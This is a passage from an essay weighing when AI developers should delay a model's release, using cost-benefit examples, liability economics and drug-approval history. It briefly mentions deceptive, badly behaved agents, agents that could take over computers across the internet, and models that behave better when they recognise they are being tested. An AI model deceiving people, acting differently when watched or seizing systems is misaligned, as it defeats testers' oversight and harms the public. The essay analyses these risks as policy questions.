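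In the table, the rival's extra risk is the same however long the hold lasts. But more users might switch each week, in which case a long hold would add more risk than a short one.

A developer probably can't estimate the chance of such an accident to within a factor of ten, and a tenfold error would change 75 days to about a week or about two years. The calculation therefore can't produce a reliable release date, but it can show testers which estimate the decision depends on, so they know what to measure next.

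### Where critics and advocates disagree

Much of the public argument is about the size of the danger. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, calls warnings of human extinction "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, accepts that caution is warranted but thinks the warnings are "becoming a panic" and that AI companies should manage the risks themselves. Trump has called the fear that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports that he also rejects a slowdown because he believes that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that the United States must therefore keep its lead over China.

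Amodei, by contrast, fears that within six to twelve months of September, a group of agents as badly behaved as those at OpenAI but more capable could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thinks society needs time to discuss how people should use AI. Altman accepts that safety cases and monitoring slow development, but wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

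Most of these people have a financial interest in the answer. Nvidia sells more chips when developers build faster. A coordinated slowdown would let OpenAI and Anthropic be careful without losing customers to each other, and Barez warns that companies could shape the rules for their own benefit. Their arguments may still be right, but whether they agree isn't strong evidence.

AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* makes a more developed case against drastic action. It argues that AI is a technology like electricity and that its effects will take decades to spread. On this view, society should become better able to withstand and recover from accidents, and drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if no such AI appears. One likely harm it mentions is inequality, which long restrictions on access could plausibly increase. But the objection hardly applies to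 delaying one deceptive model for a few weeks.

Critics of a general slowdown can still support delaying a particular model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry doesn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. This position is consistent if companies reliably notice their own faults and act on them. Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that they do, since OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble for weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

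Other supporters of safety work don't see speed as the main problem. Denis Newman-Griffis, who researches AI in health at the University of Sheffield, wants governments to set enforceable rules and complains that talk of slowing down has produced little change. Baronchelli would slow deployment while continuing the research needed to understand the risks. For a company, that means delaying a model's release while keeping together the team that studies it.

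### The developer's private sum

A developer's calculation differs from the one above because the developer bears only part of the harm from an accident and loses only part of the benefit from a delay in release. Suppose it would bear a tenth of the harm, through compensation and lost customers, and loses 4 million dollars of profit each day it waits. The fix is then worth 75 million dollars to the company, which gains by waiting up to about 19 days for it.

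If the fix takes 40 days, the public gains 350 million dollars from the hold and the company loses 85 million, so the company would be 85 million better off if its tests never found the fault. A strict gate can therefore discourage the testing it depends on. A company can weaken its testing without cheating, by giving its testers a smaller budget or choosing thresholds that its next model is unlikely to cross.

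Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes how Anthropic changed one of its conditions for release before releasing a model. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define each AI Safety Level, a level of risk with matching safeguards, before it reached the level below. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 without the detailed warning tests for level 4 that it had originally promised. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the old promise in October 2024 and that its policy did define the abilities that would require level 4. It may have had good reasons for the change, but a customer who relied on the 2023 promise would have been mistaken and might not have noticed.

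The private cost of a delay is hard to measure. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* notes that every new capability can help a company justify its next round of funding or sale of shares. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week training delay. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors didn't treat the delay as a disaster. Amodei also says that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, so restraint may benefit a company in some ways.

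If testing were mandatory, developers could no longer choose not to look for problems in their models. But the economics paper *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval is enough to produce the best outcome for society when the harm a system might do to others is very uncertain. In the paper's model, mandatory testing comes close to the best outcome if testing is cheap and developers are legally liable for the harm they cause, even when the law limits how much they can lose.

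The invented example shows that liability can help but can also go too far. If the company had to pay for the entire 50 billion dollars of harm, the fix would be worth 750 million to it and it would hold the model for up to 188 days, much longer than the 75 days that would be best for the public. This is because the company would bear all the harm but lose only 4 million of the 10 million dollars a day that users lose. If it could pay at most 20 billion before going bankrupt, it would hold the model for up to 75 days. With other figures, limited liability could easily leave the company too careless.

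Liability also works only if victims can show which model harmed them and the company still has money to pay. Neither is certain after a large cyberattack, and no payment would be adequate after a pandemic. Amodei wants regulation in addition to existing liability, and thezvi agrees that liability alone isn't enough. Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. thezvi doubts that mandatory tests would have much effect unless the law specifies what happens when a model fails.

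### What the drug-approval debate adds

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and wants the authorities to block or reverse the release of any model that doesn't meet high safety standards. Drug regulators have been arguing for more than sixty years about drugs wrongly approved or wrongly held back.

Thalidomide is the best-known false pass, meaning a harmful product that was judged safe. Around 1960, doctors in many countries gave this sedative to pregnant women, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The US Food and Drug Administration withheld approval because its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, was not satisfied with the evidence of safety. In 1962 Congress tightened the law and required companies to prove that new drugs are effective as well as safe.

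*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) argued that the new law greatly reduced the number of new drugs and cost patients more than it saved them. Other researchers disputed how much of the fall the law had caused. The debate drew attention to a difference between approving a bad drug and delaying a good one. The victims of a bad drug are easy to identify and their families can demand an inquiry, but a patient who dies waiting for a good drug usually never learns that it existed. Regulators therefore have a reason to be too cautious.

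When an AI company makes the decision itself, it may instead face pressure to release too early. It notices lost sales immediately, while the people harmed by a rare fault may be strangers who never find out which model was responsible.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* how strong the evidence for a drug should be if a regulator weighs the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one. They found that the usual statistical standard was too strict for some of the deadliest diseases and too lenient for some milder ones. The same reasoning supports different release standards for different uses of AI models. A model that helps doctors with an untreatable disease might deserve a looser standard than a shopping assistant, as long as it doesn't also help someone make a weapon.

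That condition is where the comparison starts to break down. A drug mainly endangers the patient who takes it, and a dying patient can reasonably accept a large risk. The people harmed by an AI-assisted attack have accepted nothing. Other differences also make drug trials a poor guide:

- A drug can't recognise that it is in a trial and behave better.
- A tablet stays chemically the same after approval, while a new scaffold can give a model abilities that nobody tested.
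- Most side effects occur at a fairly steady rate, whereas attackers look for the one request that works and then repeat it.
- Drug trials can take years, by which time a frontier model would be several generations out of date.
- A regulator can recall most of a bad drug, but nobody can recall copies of a model's published weights.

The most useful feature of drug trials is that they measure how much a drug helps as well as how much it harms, so the regulator can compare the two. Before an AI model is released, testers usually look hard for dangers but rarely estimate what people would lose by waiting. In the invented example, that loss was 10 million dollars a day, and the 75-day limit depended on it as much as on the chance of an accident.
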